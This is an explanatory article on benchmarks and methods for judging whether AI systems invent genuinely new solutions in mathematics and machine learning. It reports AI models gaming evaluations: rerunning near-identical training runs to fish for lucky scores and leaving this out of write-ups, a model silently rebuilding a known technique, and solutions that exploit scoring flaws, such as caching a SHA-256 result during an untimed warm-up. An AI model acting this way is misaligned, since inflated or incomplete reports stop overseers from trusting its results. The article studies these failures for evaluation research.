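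Most of the questions concern mathematics and science, but some ask for things somebody may well know, such as the title of a science-fiction book, given part of its plot. Nie and colleagues accept that people may have solved some of the questions elsewhere, so a correct answer may not be new.

The first stage of marking uses "validators", language models that look for reasons to reject an answer. In the standard version, a model guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the real question. It then checks for factual and logical errors, and judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each step, and the answer must pass every time.

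Nie and colleagues tested their validators on 500 answers to exam questions with known solutions. The best validator, which required two models to agree, passed 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, a precision of 40%. It rejected the other 49 correct answers, so its recall was about 25%.

Precision gets worse when correct answers are rarer. If a share $\pi$ of the answers is correct, and the validator passes a share $r$ of the correct answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, then

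$$
\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}
$$

In the test, 13% of the answers were correct and the validator passed about 5.5% of the wrong ones, which gives a precision of 40%. If only 3% of the answers had been correct, the same validator's precision would have been about 12%.

Models did similarly poorly on the unsolved questions. At least one model's answer passed validation for 144 of the 500 questions. People checked 91 of these and confirmed a correct answer for 10 (11%), six of them in mathematics. A common failure was citing nonexistent references, which the validator did not catch.

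Pass rates are a bad guide to which model is best. On the project's website, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, GPT-5 has the highest pass rate, with 88 questions passed, but no confirmed answers. The older o3 Pro has 75 passes and four confirmed answers, though GPT-5 may have had fewer of its answers checked.

In June 2026 the website still listed ten solved questions, the same number as in the 2025 paper. Community checking seems to have made little progress, and the newest OpenAI model listed was GPT-5, so the figures are an outdated measure of what AI can do.

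### Problems that matter but resist checking

Problems whose solutions a program can check are a small and unusual part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object with certain properties. In the editorial board's comments in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example, since a disproof would suit the format but a proof would not.

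Epoch's list leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where checkable problems are easier to find. Epoch acknowledges that AI may be especially well suited to such problems, so success on the list may not carry over to the rest of mathematics.

A program may also check something weaker than what mathematicians care about. Litt notes that several of Epoch's problems require a new record, which a system might achieve with more computing power and no new idea. HorizonMath, another set of open problems, accepts some proposed formulas if they match a known value to many digits. It therefore needs a language model to reject formulas with the number written into them.

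Formal proofs avoid some of these difficulties. In the set of 68 Erdős problems that Bloom chose for Epoch, a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The conjectures can be general statements, and they can turn out to be false. But someone must first be able to state the problem in Lean, and writing the proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page AI proof about distances between points. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the original could cite.

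With a budget of \$300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model could find a correct argument but reach the budget limit before it finished writing the argument in Lean.

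## Tasks that ask for a new method in machine learning and engineering

A new method in machine learning or engineering can be slightly better than the old one, whereas a proof either settles an open problem or fails. Tests of invention in these fields therefore measure how much a system improves on what existed before. In some tests, the system must match the gain from a recent human innovation that it has not been shown. In others, it must beat the best known solution. In both cases, a system can often raise its score by combining known techniques well, so a better score does not prove that it produced a new idea.

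### The innovation that Epoch AI withheld

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI evaluation in which a model has to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch then compares the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique that human researchers published in January 2026.

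In a common form of post-training, a model attempts a problem and earns a reward if its final answer is right. One reward for a long answer does not show which step went wrong. SDPO gets more information out of each attempt. The model writes an answer and receives feedback, such as a correct solution. The same model then goes through its answer again with the feedback in view, acting as its own teacher. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the resulting training signal for each token of the answer, here in simplified notation:

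$$
A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}
$$

Here $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the answer up to that point. $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the token. Suppose the model gives a wrong digit in a calculation a probability of 0.6. Given the correct solution, it assigns the same digit a probability of only 0.1. The signal is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes that digit less likely. A correct step whose probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9 gets a signal of about +0.4.

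*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) found that SDPO beat GRPO, a standard method that scores each answer as a whole, in almost all runs. On a chemistry task, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SDPO took 50 minutes to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in five hours. After five hours, SDPO's accuracy was more than 10 points higher.

SDPO closely resembles other techniques. An earlier one, on-policy distillation, also corrects a model token by token but needs a second model as the teacher. A clever change to a known technique could therefore have matched SDPO, so InnovationEval does not require an unprecedented idea.

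### What the models achieved

Epoch tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. According to Owen and Bye, neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and both worked in a sandbox without internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to come up with ideas, run experiments and try to beat a strong existing baseline.

The headline result is a share of the human gain, which amounts to

$$
\text{share}=\frac{S_{\text{system}}-S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{SDPO}}-S_{\text{baseline}}}
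$$

where each $S$ is a score on the same test. If the baseline scored 60 and SDPO 70, for example, a system with 63.5 would have achieved 35% of the gain.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only improvements within the rules, the share fell to 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

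Both models' claims exceeded their results. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation, which can easily make a useless method look good. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above average. On a test where the human innovation gained 5 points, luck alone would look like 30% of that gain.

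The models' transcripts show that both recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's write-up didn't mention reruns at all. Both write-ups described their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but a person had to check every result regardless.

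Epoch also tested models that probably knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out during the project, and both showed signs of having memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra achieved the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention this, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

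These extra runs show that a model can know the idea and still fall short, so the 15% may reflect poor execution as well as a lack of ideas. They also suggest that 100% is a demanding standard, because a model must match the published implementation too.

### Published papers with the key idea removed

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) apply the same design in *InnovatorBench*, which has 20 tasks from 14 influential papers on language models. They take the code that accompanies each paper, remove the part that implements its main idea, delete the version history and make sure that the rest still runs. The agent gets data, computing power and a description of the goal, and can submit up to four times. The baseline scores near 0 and the paper's own solution scores about 80, so a better solution can score higher.

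Each task also has an optional hint, which an experienced researcher can follow to get about 80% of the score. With the hint, the task therefore tests whether an agent can carry out someone else's idea. Wu and colleagues switched the hints off for their main evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. The models showed promise on tasks that mainly required code but struggled to design algorithms, where small mistakes can ruin a result. They were also impatient, managed computing resources badly and relied on standard templates.

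An idea removed from the code may still be in a model's training data, because the papers were public. The software in which the agents worked also offers web search. InnovatorBench is therefore a weaker test than InnovationEval of whether a system can come up with an idea it has not seen, although it covers far more ideas.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried to reduce this risk by choosing papers that probably appeared after the models' training data ended. They started with 1,387 prominent conference papers from 2025 and kept five, on subjects from reinforcement learning to materials science. They removed each paper's method from its code, then put the method back to check that they could reproduce the published scores.

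An agent built on GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times, with up to 24 hours per run. It beat the existing baselines in 1 of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. But that one run also beat the method in the withheld paper, which was a 2025 Spotlight paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper was about explaining which parts of a time series, such as a sequence of sensor readings, led a model to its prediction. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between what they could do occasionally and what they did reliably.

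Garikaparthi and colleagues report "normalised performance", the agent's score divided by the score of the withheld method. This is easy to confuse with InnovationEval's share of the gain, but it can be close to 1 even if the agent invented nothing. If the baseline scores 80 and the withheld method scores 84, an agent that resubmits the baseline has a normalised performance of 80/84, or 0.95, but has achieved 0% of the gain.

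### Unpublished papers graded by their authors

A fixed score cannot reward a system for asking a better question or recognising that an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the score with human judgment. In its "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper review the result as they would a conference submission.

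The team took its questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, another leading conference. The first question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tables has learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, \$3,000 for its own reasoning, a further budget for experiments and full web access.

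The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one software bug that the team had to patch. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

Yet the authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 and the data-shift paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, and both authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the data-shift run, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the intended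 kind could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their \$3,000 unspent.

Unlike the models in InnovationEval, these agents did not inflate their results. They started with bold claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. This may be because they had no single number to raise, but the two projects also used different models, so the cause is unclear.

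The researchers who wrote the original papers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and disclose that some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, the complaints about weak data and unsupported conclusions do not depend on a preference for a particular method. The team also reran the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own Codex software. Sol spent its \$3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and did not produce a novel contribution either.

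The difference between engineering and judgment matters for predictions about how much AI will speed up research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the experiment, cites Amdahl's law, by which the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI did half the work a hundred times faster and the other half took as long as before, the whole project would go only about twice as fast.

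### Improving on the best known solution

*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the second design and measures improvement separately from novelty. The researchers collected 197 tasks from competitions and classic problems in engineering and science, then removed any that lacked usable data, a reliable scoring program or a reference solution. The remaining 18 all have known solutions that leave room for improvement. The agent doesn't see these solutions, but its score depends on them.

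The performance of a solution $s$ is $V(s)=C(s)\cdot R(s)$. $C(s)$ is 1 if the solution obeys the rules of the task and 0 if it does not, and $R(s)$ measures how well it meets the goal. If $S_{\text{known}}$ is the set of known solutions, the performance gain is

$$
G(s)=V(s)-\max_{h\in S_{\text{known}}}V(h)
$$

and the novelty is

$$
N(s)=C(s)\cdot\min_{h\in S_{\text{known}}}D(s,h)
$$

where $D(s,h)$ is the difference between two methods, as judged by an AI agent that compares them. Taking the minimum means that a solution counts as novel only if it differs from every known one.

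In an invented example, the task is to pack parcels into containers with as little empty space as possible. Two methods are already known: method A fills 90% of the space and method B fills 92%. The table shows scores for four new solutions, with differences on a made-up scale from 0 to 100.

| New solution | Space filled (%) | Difference from A | Difference from B | G | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
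| Refined version of B | 94 | 55 | 20 | +2 | 20 |
| Different approach | 92 | 70 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Very different approach | 75 | 85 | 80 | −17 | 80 |
| Parcels overlap, so invalid | 97 | 90 | 90 | −92 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues would call the refined version a "performance innovation", because it is better but not very different. The different approach is a "conceptual innovation", because it matches the best known result in a new way. A solution that filled 96% of the space and had a novelty of 65 would be a "breakthrough". The very different approach is an unsuccessful experiment, despite its high novelty.

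The novelty score depends on how complete the set of known solutions is. Suppose a shipping company already uses a method C that differs from the "different approach" by only 5. Adding C to the set would cut the novelty of that approach from 65 to 5. A method with a high $N$ is therefore unlike those the researchers collected, but it may already exist elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues tested three agent frameworks, MLAB, CodeAct and AIDE, mainly with DeepSeek-v3.1 but also with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On complex tasks, the agents did much worse than the best human solutions. Some of their approaches were highly novel but not robust enough to perform well. All these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of current performance. They do show why novelty and performance should be scored together, since a novelty score alone would have overstated the agents' ability to invent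 useful methods.

### Adapting methods and inventing them

A larger study, *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), looked at what kind of solution earns a high score. It tested seven models on 36 tasks in areas such as model development, system optimisation and programming graphics chips. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0. Each task starts with a working but deliberately poor solution, and the agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. A program scores the result against the starting version and an expert's solution.

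Each model attempted every task three times, and Li and colleagues analysed the best attempt at each, for a total of 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted them into eight categories using the code, the record of changes and the agent's journal. In the largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), the models added several established techniques to a standard approach. After the researchers checked every candidate by hand, only three solutions (1.2%) were still classed as novel.

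Even these three used familiar components in an unexpected way, which makes them recombinations in the broad sense:

- GLM-5.2 combined two known techniques to build a circuit that compares numbers without any spare working bits.
- Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how parts of the image move and then correcting the result.
- LongCat-2.0 found a small set of bits in a neural network's normalisation layers that acts as a chokepoint for the whole network.

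None of the three novel solutions came from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, the two models with the highest peak scores. This is only weak evidence that stronger models are less inventive, because if all seven models had been equally likely to produce a novel solution, all three would have come from the other five about 36% of the time.

Sixteen solutions, more than five times the number of novel solutions, exploited a weakness in the scoring. GPT-5.5 produced eight of them, 22% of its 36 best solutions. Another of the team's experiments shows how such a shortcut works. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns data into a short fingerprint. It stored the fingerprint during an untimed warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. The calculation was no faster, but the model's best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a program that measures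 only time cannot distinguish this shortcut from a new, faster algorithm.

The 1.2% figure may understate how often the models produced original methods. The researchers checked by hand only the solutions that Opus 4.8 had labelled novel, so they would have missed any novel solution that it labelled otherwise. They also left out each model's two lower-scoring attempts at a task, so an original method did not count if the same model scored slightly higher with a standard one on another attempt.

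### How far the results generalise

InnovationEval compares models with only one human innovation, SDPO, which is risky because an agent's results can vary widely between problems. In ResearchGym, an agent surpassed human researchers in one of three runs on the time-series paper but never beat the baseline on any of the other four papers. A model that fails to match SDPO might likewise succeed on a different problem.

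Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog how they asked automated researchers to devise training methods and data that would reduce 10 kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted problems and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This shows that AI systems can develop useful training methods, but it doesn't establish that those methods are new.

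The choice of SDPO also favours the human side, because Epoch picked it after it had succeeded, and most research ideas fail. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same starting code and 3,000 GPU-hours, without telling them about SDPO, and record how often they found something as good. ResearchGym has the same bias, because its tasks came from papers that conferences had singled out for praise.

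A system might also have a good idea that does not raise its score on the chosen test. A training method that gave the same accuracy with half the memory could be valuable and still achieve 0% of SDPO's gain. It would still earn credit for novelty in InnoGym, and a human reviewer could recognise its value. But this seems to explain little in the actual experiments. Owen and Bye examined the methods as well as the scores and found no useful innovation. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' ideas were close to the authors' own, and the papers failed because of how the agents tested those ideas.

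It is harder to judge how much better newer models would do. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Fable 5 may also be a poor guide to what AI could do even in mid-2026, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note. They left Fable 5 out of their own main experiments and plan to test it along with Opus 5.

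GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 failed to match SDPO even though they probably had information about it, which is some evidence against a sudden leap. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) provides more. It reports that in a November 2026 test, five models given 12 hours and powerful NVIDIA chips for their experiments all fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research challenges.

But neither result shows how often the newest models would come up with a comparable method on their own. Epoch can't use the SDPO paper to test a model that has trained on it, so it needs a newer innovation for each generation of models. If that innovation is easier or harder to match than SDPO, a change in the score may not reflect a change in the models.

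## Telling a new solution from a found or recombined one

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on InnovationEval by partly rebuilding a technique it had probably seen in training, and nobody could have known this from the score alone. To judge whether a solution is new, someone has to compare it with earlier work. Four questions organise the comparison:

| Question | Evidence for "yes" | What "yes" means |
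|---|---|---|
| Is the answer already published? | A publication that gives the answer | The result is not new to the world |
| Is the argument a close copy of an earlier one? | A step-by-step match with an earlier text | The argument is not new to the world |
| Are the parts known but the combination new? | An earlier source for every part but none for the whole | The solution is a new recombination |
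| Does it introduce a concept or technique that did not exist? | No earlier source for the central idea, even after experts have looked for one | The solution adds a new idea |

The result and the argument need separate checks, because an old result can have a new argument, as with Erdős Problem 281.

### Is the answer already published?

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney saw Problem 339 on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems and thought it looked too easy to be open. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Sawhney entered the problem into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, used the same approach to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

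This method lets the searcher enter the problem itself instead of guessing which words an earlier author used. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that GPT-5 never invented a reference in these searches, though it sometimes exaggerated partial progress.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how people then misdescribed what GPT-5 had done. Sellke wrote that the problems were "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, changed this to "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

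In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that GPT-5 had presented answers from the internet as its own. That seems unfair, since Sawhney had learned from GPT-5 that a reference existed.

A model can also output a proof with no indication that the result is old. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a GPT-5.2 proof of Problem 333 that he and Liam Price believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an open Erdős problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user found that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. It was the second time Barreto had made this mistake, and he asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

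Existing solutions can be very hard to find. Howlett reports that Google's Gemini found the answer to Problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose author didn't realise the remark solved an Erdős problem. Even experts can overlook their own work. The mathematician Martin Hairer contributed a problem to the February batch of First Proof, and a partial proof then turned up in an archived copy of his personal website.

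A simple formula gives the risk that a search has missed an earlier solution. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the problems a model solves already have published solutions, and that a search finds an existing solution with probability $d$. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a published solution exists anyway is

$$
\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}
$$

In the Gemini study of 700 Erdős problems, 9 of the 13 problems the system addressed already had solutions in the literature, so $\pi$ was about 70%. At that rate, if a search that would catch 90% of existing solutions finds nothing, there is still about an 18% chance that the answer is old. If the search would catch 99% of them, the chance is about 2%.

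### When the earlier work is unpublished

A literature search cannot find unpublished work, which became a problem for Anthropic in September 2026. The company announced that its Claude agents had discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the repeating bacterial DNA that led to modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the agents worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents had searched for 21 hours. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) explains that the agents flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, and that Anthropic said nobody had catalogued this pattern before. The system's function was unknown.

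Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who worked at the University of Copenhagen, replied that the Copenhagen team had found the pattern first. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team said it had studied the same enzymes for four years. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre pointed to unpublished doctoral work. The team had also discussed its research with Claude, so Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations.

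In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic answered in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Claude does not train on users' conversations and that the company's biologists cannot read them.

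Dated drafts or a thesis could settle whether the Copenhagen team found the pattern first. If they did, it was not new to the world, even if they hadn't published it, but it could still have been new to Claude. Two groups studying similar DNA data can easily notice the same thing, so the match alone is weak evidence of a leak. But outsiders can't rule out a leak, because only Anthropic can inspect Claude's training data. The instructions Anthropic's scientists gave the agents would help show how much people had guided the search.

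Other biologists objected that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Their objection is a good reason not to compare the find with CRISPR yet, but it concerns value more than novelty.

### Is the argument a close copy?

In First Proof, referees who knew Richard Schwartz's paper spotted the uncited borrowing from it. Reviewers who don't know the source, or aren't looking for one, can easily miss a copied idea. In a 2024 study, experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than human ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to assume that a document copies earlier work and to try to find the source.

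The experts examined 50 AI-written documents on language processing and machine learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 for the experiment, four were showcase proposals from the 2024 study, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant the document's method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant much of the method came from two or three earlier works.

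Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected sources to check every score of 4 or 5. These researchers confirmed a 5 for seven documents and a 4 for five, together 24% of the total. The figure was 36% including cases where the researchers could not be reached.

One of the showcase proposals suggested measuring a language model's uncertainty by building a "resonance graph" of its answers. A 2023 paper had described the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". Every part of the proposal's method had a counterpart in the paper, and its authors confirmed the match. The experts in the 2024 study had not noticed the match.

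The 24% is not a general rate of AI plagiarism. The instructions may have made the experts too suspicious, and source authors lowered four scores by at least two points. But the experts also had limited time and may have missed some sources. Gupta and Pruthi did not test human-written proposals the same way, so the study can't show that AI copies more than people do. The 24% also includes two kinds of plagiarism. Only 14% of the documents were confirmed close copies. The other 10% drew on two or three works without credit, which is bad scholarship but may still produce a new combination.

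Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, to test whether software could detect the copying. Given both the proposal and its source, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to search for the source, GPT-4o detected 69% and Claude 51%. The academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin detected none of the 36 copies they were tested on. The main difficulty was therefore finding the source rather than recognising the similarity. Because every proposal in this test was a copy, the results don't show how often the same tools would wrongly flag an original proposal as copied.

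### Are the parts known but the combination new?

Howlett reports that AI helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of this help was literature search, but in many cases language models combined known theorems into new or improved solutions. To confirm that such a solution is a new recombination, someone has to trace each part to a source and check that nobody had combined them before.

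It is harder to tell whether the combination was new to the system, since outsiders cannot search the training data of leading models. Researchers can get around this by training a small model themselves. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, did this with mathematics problems from 40 templates. They based their three tests loosely on Boden's types of creativity:

| Type of generalisation | Example of training problems | Example of a test problem |
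|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that a few given letters can form, case by case | Count the words of length $n$ when there are $n-1$ copies each of three letters |

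The transformative example needs a different approach. Suppose that $n$ is 5, so there are four copies each of A, B and C. Pretending that the supply is unlimited is much quicker than working through every possible mix of letters. There are then $3^5 = 243$ five-letter words, and only AAAAA, BBBBB and CCCCC need more copies than are available. The answer is 240, and the general formula is $3^n - 3$.

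For each setting, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 problems. They tested it before and after training, on problems like those in the training set and on problems that required the new kind of generalisation.

Exploratory generalisation improved most, though unevenly. On logic puzzles, the model started at 30% accuracy and gained 61 percentage points on familiar difficulty levels and 53 on harder ones. In geometry it gained 31 points on familiar levels but only 8 on harder ones. Training on the two easiest levels of greatest-common-divisor problems raised accuracy on the third level from 6% to 10%. On the fifth level, accuracy stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

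The model learned individual skills well but seldom learned to combine them. Its accuracy on one type of polygon problem rose by nearly 70 points from a base of 13%. On problems that combined skills, most gains were around 6 points or less, and the two most successful pairs of skills brought gains of 7.5 and 15 points. Training on common divisors and polynomial roots separately did not help with problems that needed both.

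On transformative problems, accuracy usually stayed near zero after this training. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but only because the old method still worked on some easy versions. In another setting, which involved matrix rank, accuracy on the unusual problems fell from 70% to 40%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone does not produce the creative leaps that transformative problems require. The matrix result suggests a narrower conclusion, because Qwen could already solve most of those problems and got worse at them after training on 1,000 examples of one method. OMEGA therefore shows what a short, narrow course of training adds, which may be much less than a model can learn from broad training. Sun and colleagues also controlled only this last stage of training, so Qwen's earlier training data may have included some of the combinations.

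Failing a harder problem also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the right method. When the larger model DeepSeek-R1 got matrix problems wrong, it spent about 65% of its reasoning on calculation at the easiest level but less than 40% at the hardest, where it guessed more. Both models are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can now combine.

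### Does it introduce a new concept or technique?

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The tools already existed, so the proof is best described as a recombination.

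It was nevertheless a major result. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Within days, mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems. A group of four mathematicians, including Bloom, disproved a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

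Influence alone can't show that a solution contains a new concept, because a new use of old tools can be just as influential. Experts also have to search for earlier versions of the central idea and find none. Even then they may disagree, since a sufficiently original way of applying number theory to geometry could count as a new technique. Boden's account of transformational creativity has the same difficulty.

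### Can language models judge novelty?

Expert comparison is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models could do it instead. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. They derived a score for each idea from reviewers' ratings, from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"), and left out papers on which the reviewers strongly disagreed.

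Seven models received a summary of each idea along with the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average. Schopf and Färber measured their accuracy with the F1 score, calculated separately for each of the five levels:

$$
F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}
$$

Here $P$ is the share of the model's labels at that level that were correct, and $R$ is the share of the ideas at that level that it found. The macro-average is the plain average of the five scores, so rare levels count as much as common ones. GPT-5 had the highest score, 17.2 out of 100.

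That is no better than chance, because choosing scores at random would give about 18.5. The best models' scores were off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would have produced an average error of 0.86. The models mostly chose 3 or 4, and none correctly identified any "not novel" ideas, although the test set contained only 15. Their reasons were often similar to the reviewers', but they failed to turn them into the right score.

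The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the reviewers had read the full papers and novelty scores are partly a matter of taste. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, a model's plausible explanation of why an idea is new is not enough to show that the idea is new.

In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models for written assessments of novelty instead of scores. They compared the models' assessments of 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, with the reviewers' comments. The best general-purpose model, GPT-4o, made at most 24% of the reviewers' points about novelty. SEA-E, a model trained on peer reviews, reached 27%. GPT-4o was less critical than the reviewers, while another review-trained model, SEA-S, was more critical and sometimes invented faults.

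NovBench is a limited test of whether a model can recognise an old idea, because the models mainly saw the authors' own claims of novelty. One of its measures rewards repeating those claims. On that measure, GPT-4o scored 3.7 out of 5 and the human reviewers scored 2.8, probably because the reviewers relied on their knowledge of the field.

Models seem more reliable at comparing two specific texts, as when Gupta and Pruthi gave them a disguised copy along with its source. The AI judge behind InnoGym's novelty score does something closer to this. A sensible approach is therefore to use current models to find possible sources and point out similarities, and to have experts decide whether a solution is new.

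### Is recombination real novelty?

Some people argue that language models cannot produce anything truly new because they only rearrange their training data. On this view, a system has discovered nothing if every part of its solution was already known.

A rule that no recombination counts as new would exclude nearly all of mathematics, since every proof combines accepted assumptions and rules of inference. It would also ignore how hard it can be to find the right combination. A field with 1,000 known techniques has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of them are useless for any given problem, and someone who knows every technique may still not know which ones will work together.

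Human researchers recombine too. Sun and colleagues give the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which integrated several existing methods. Schopf and Färber count a new combination of known elements as a form of novelty. In their data, about 59% of the ideas scored 3 or lower on their scale, meaning they offered at most a new combination, a new application or an incremental improvement. This is only a rough estimate of how often researchers recombine, because Schopf and Färber converted the reviewers' ratings to a new scale. But it suggests that a test giving no credit for recombination would also fail much of the work people submit to a leading conference.

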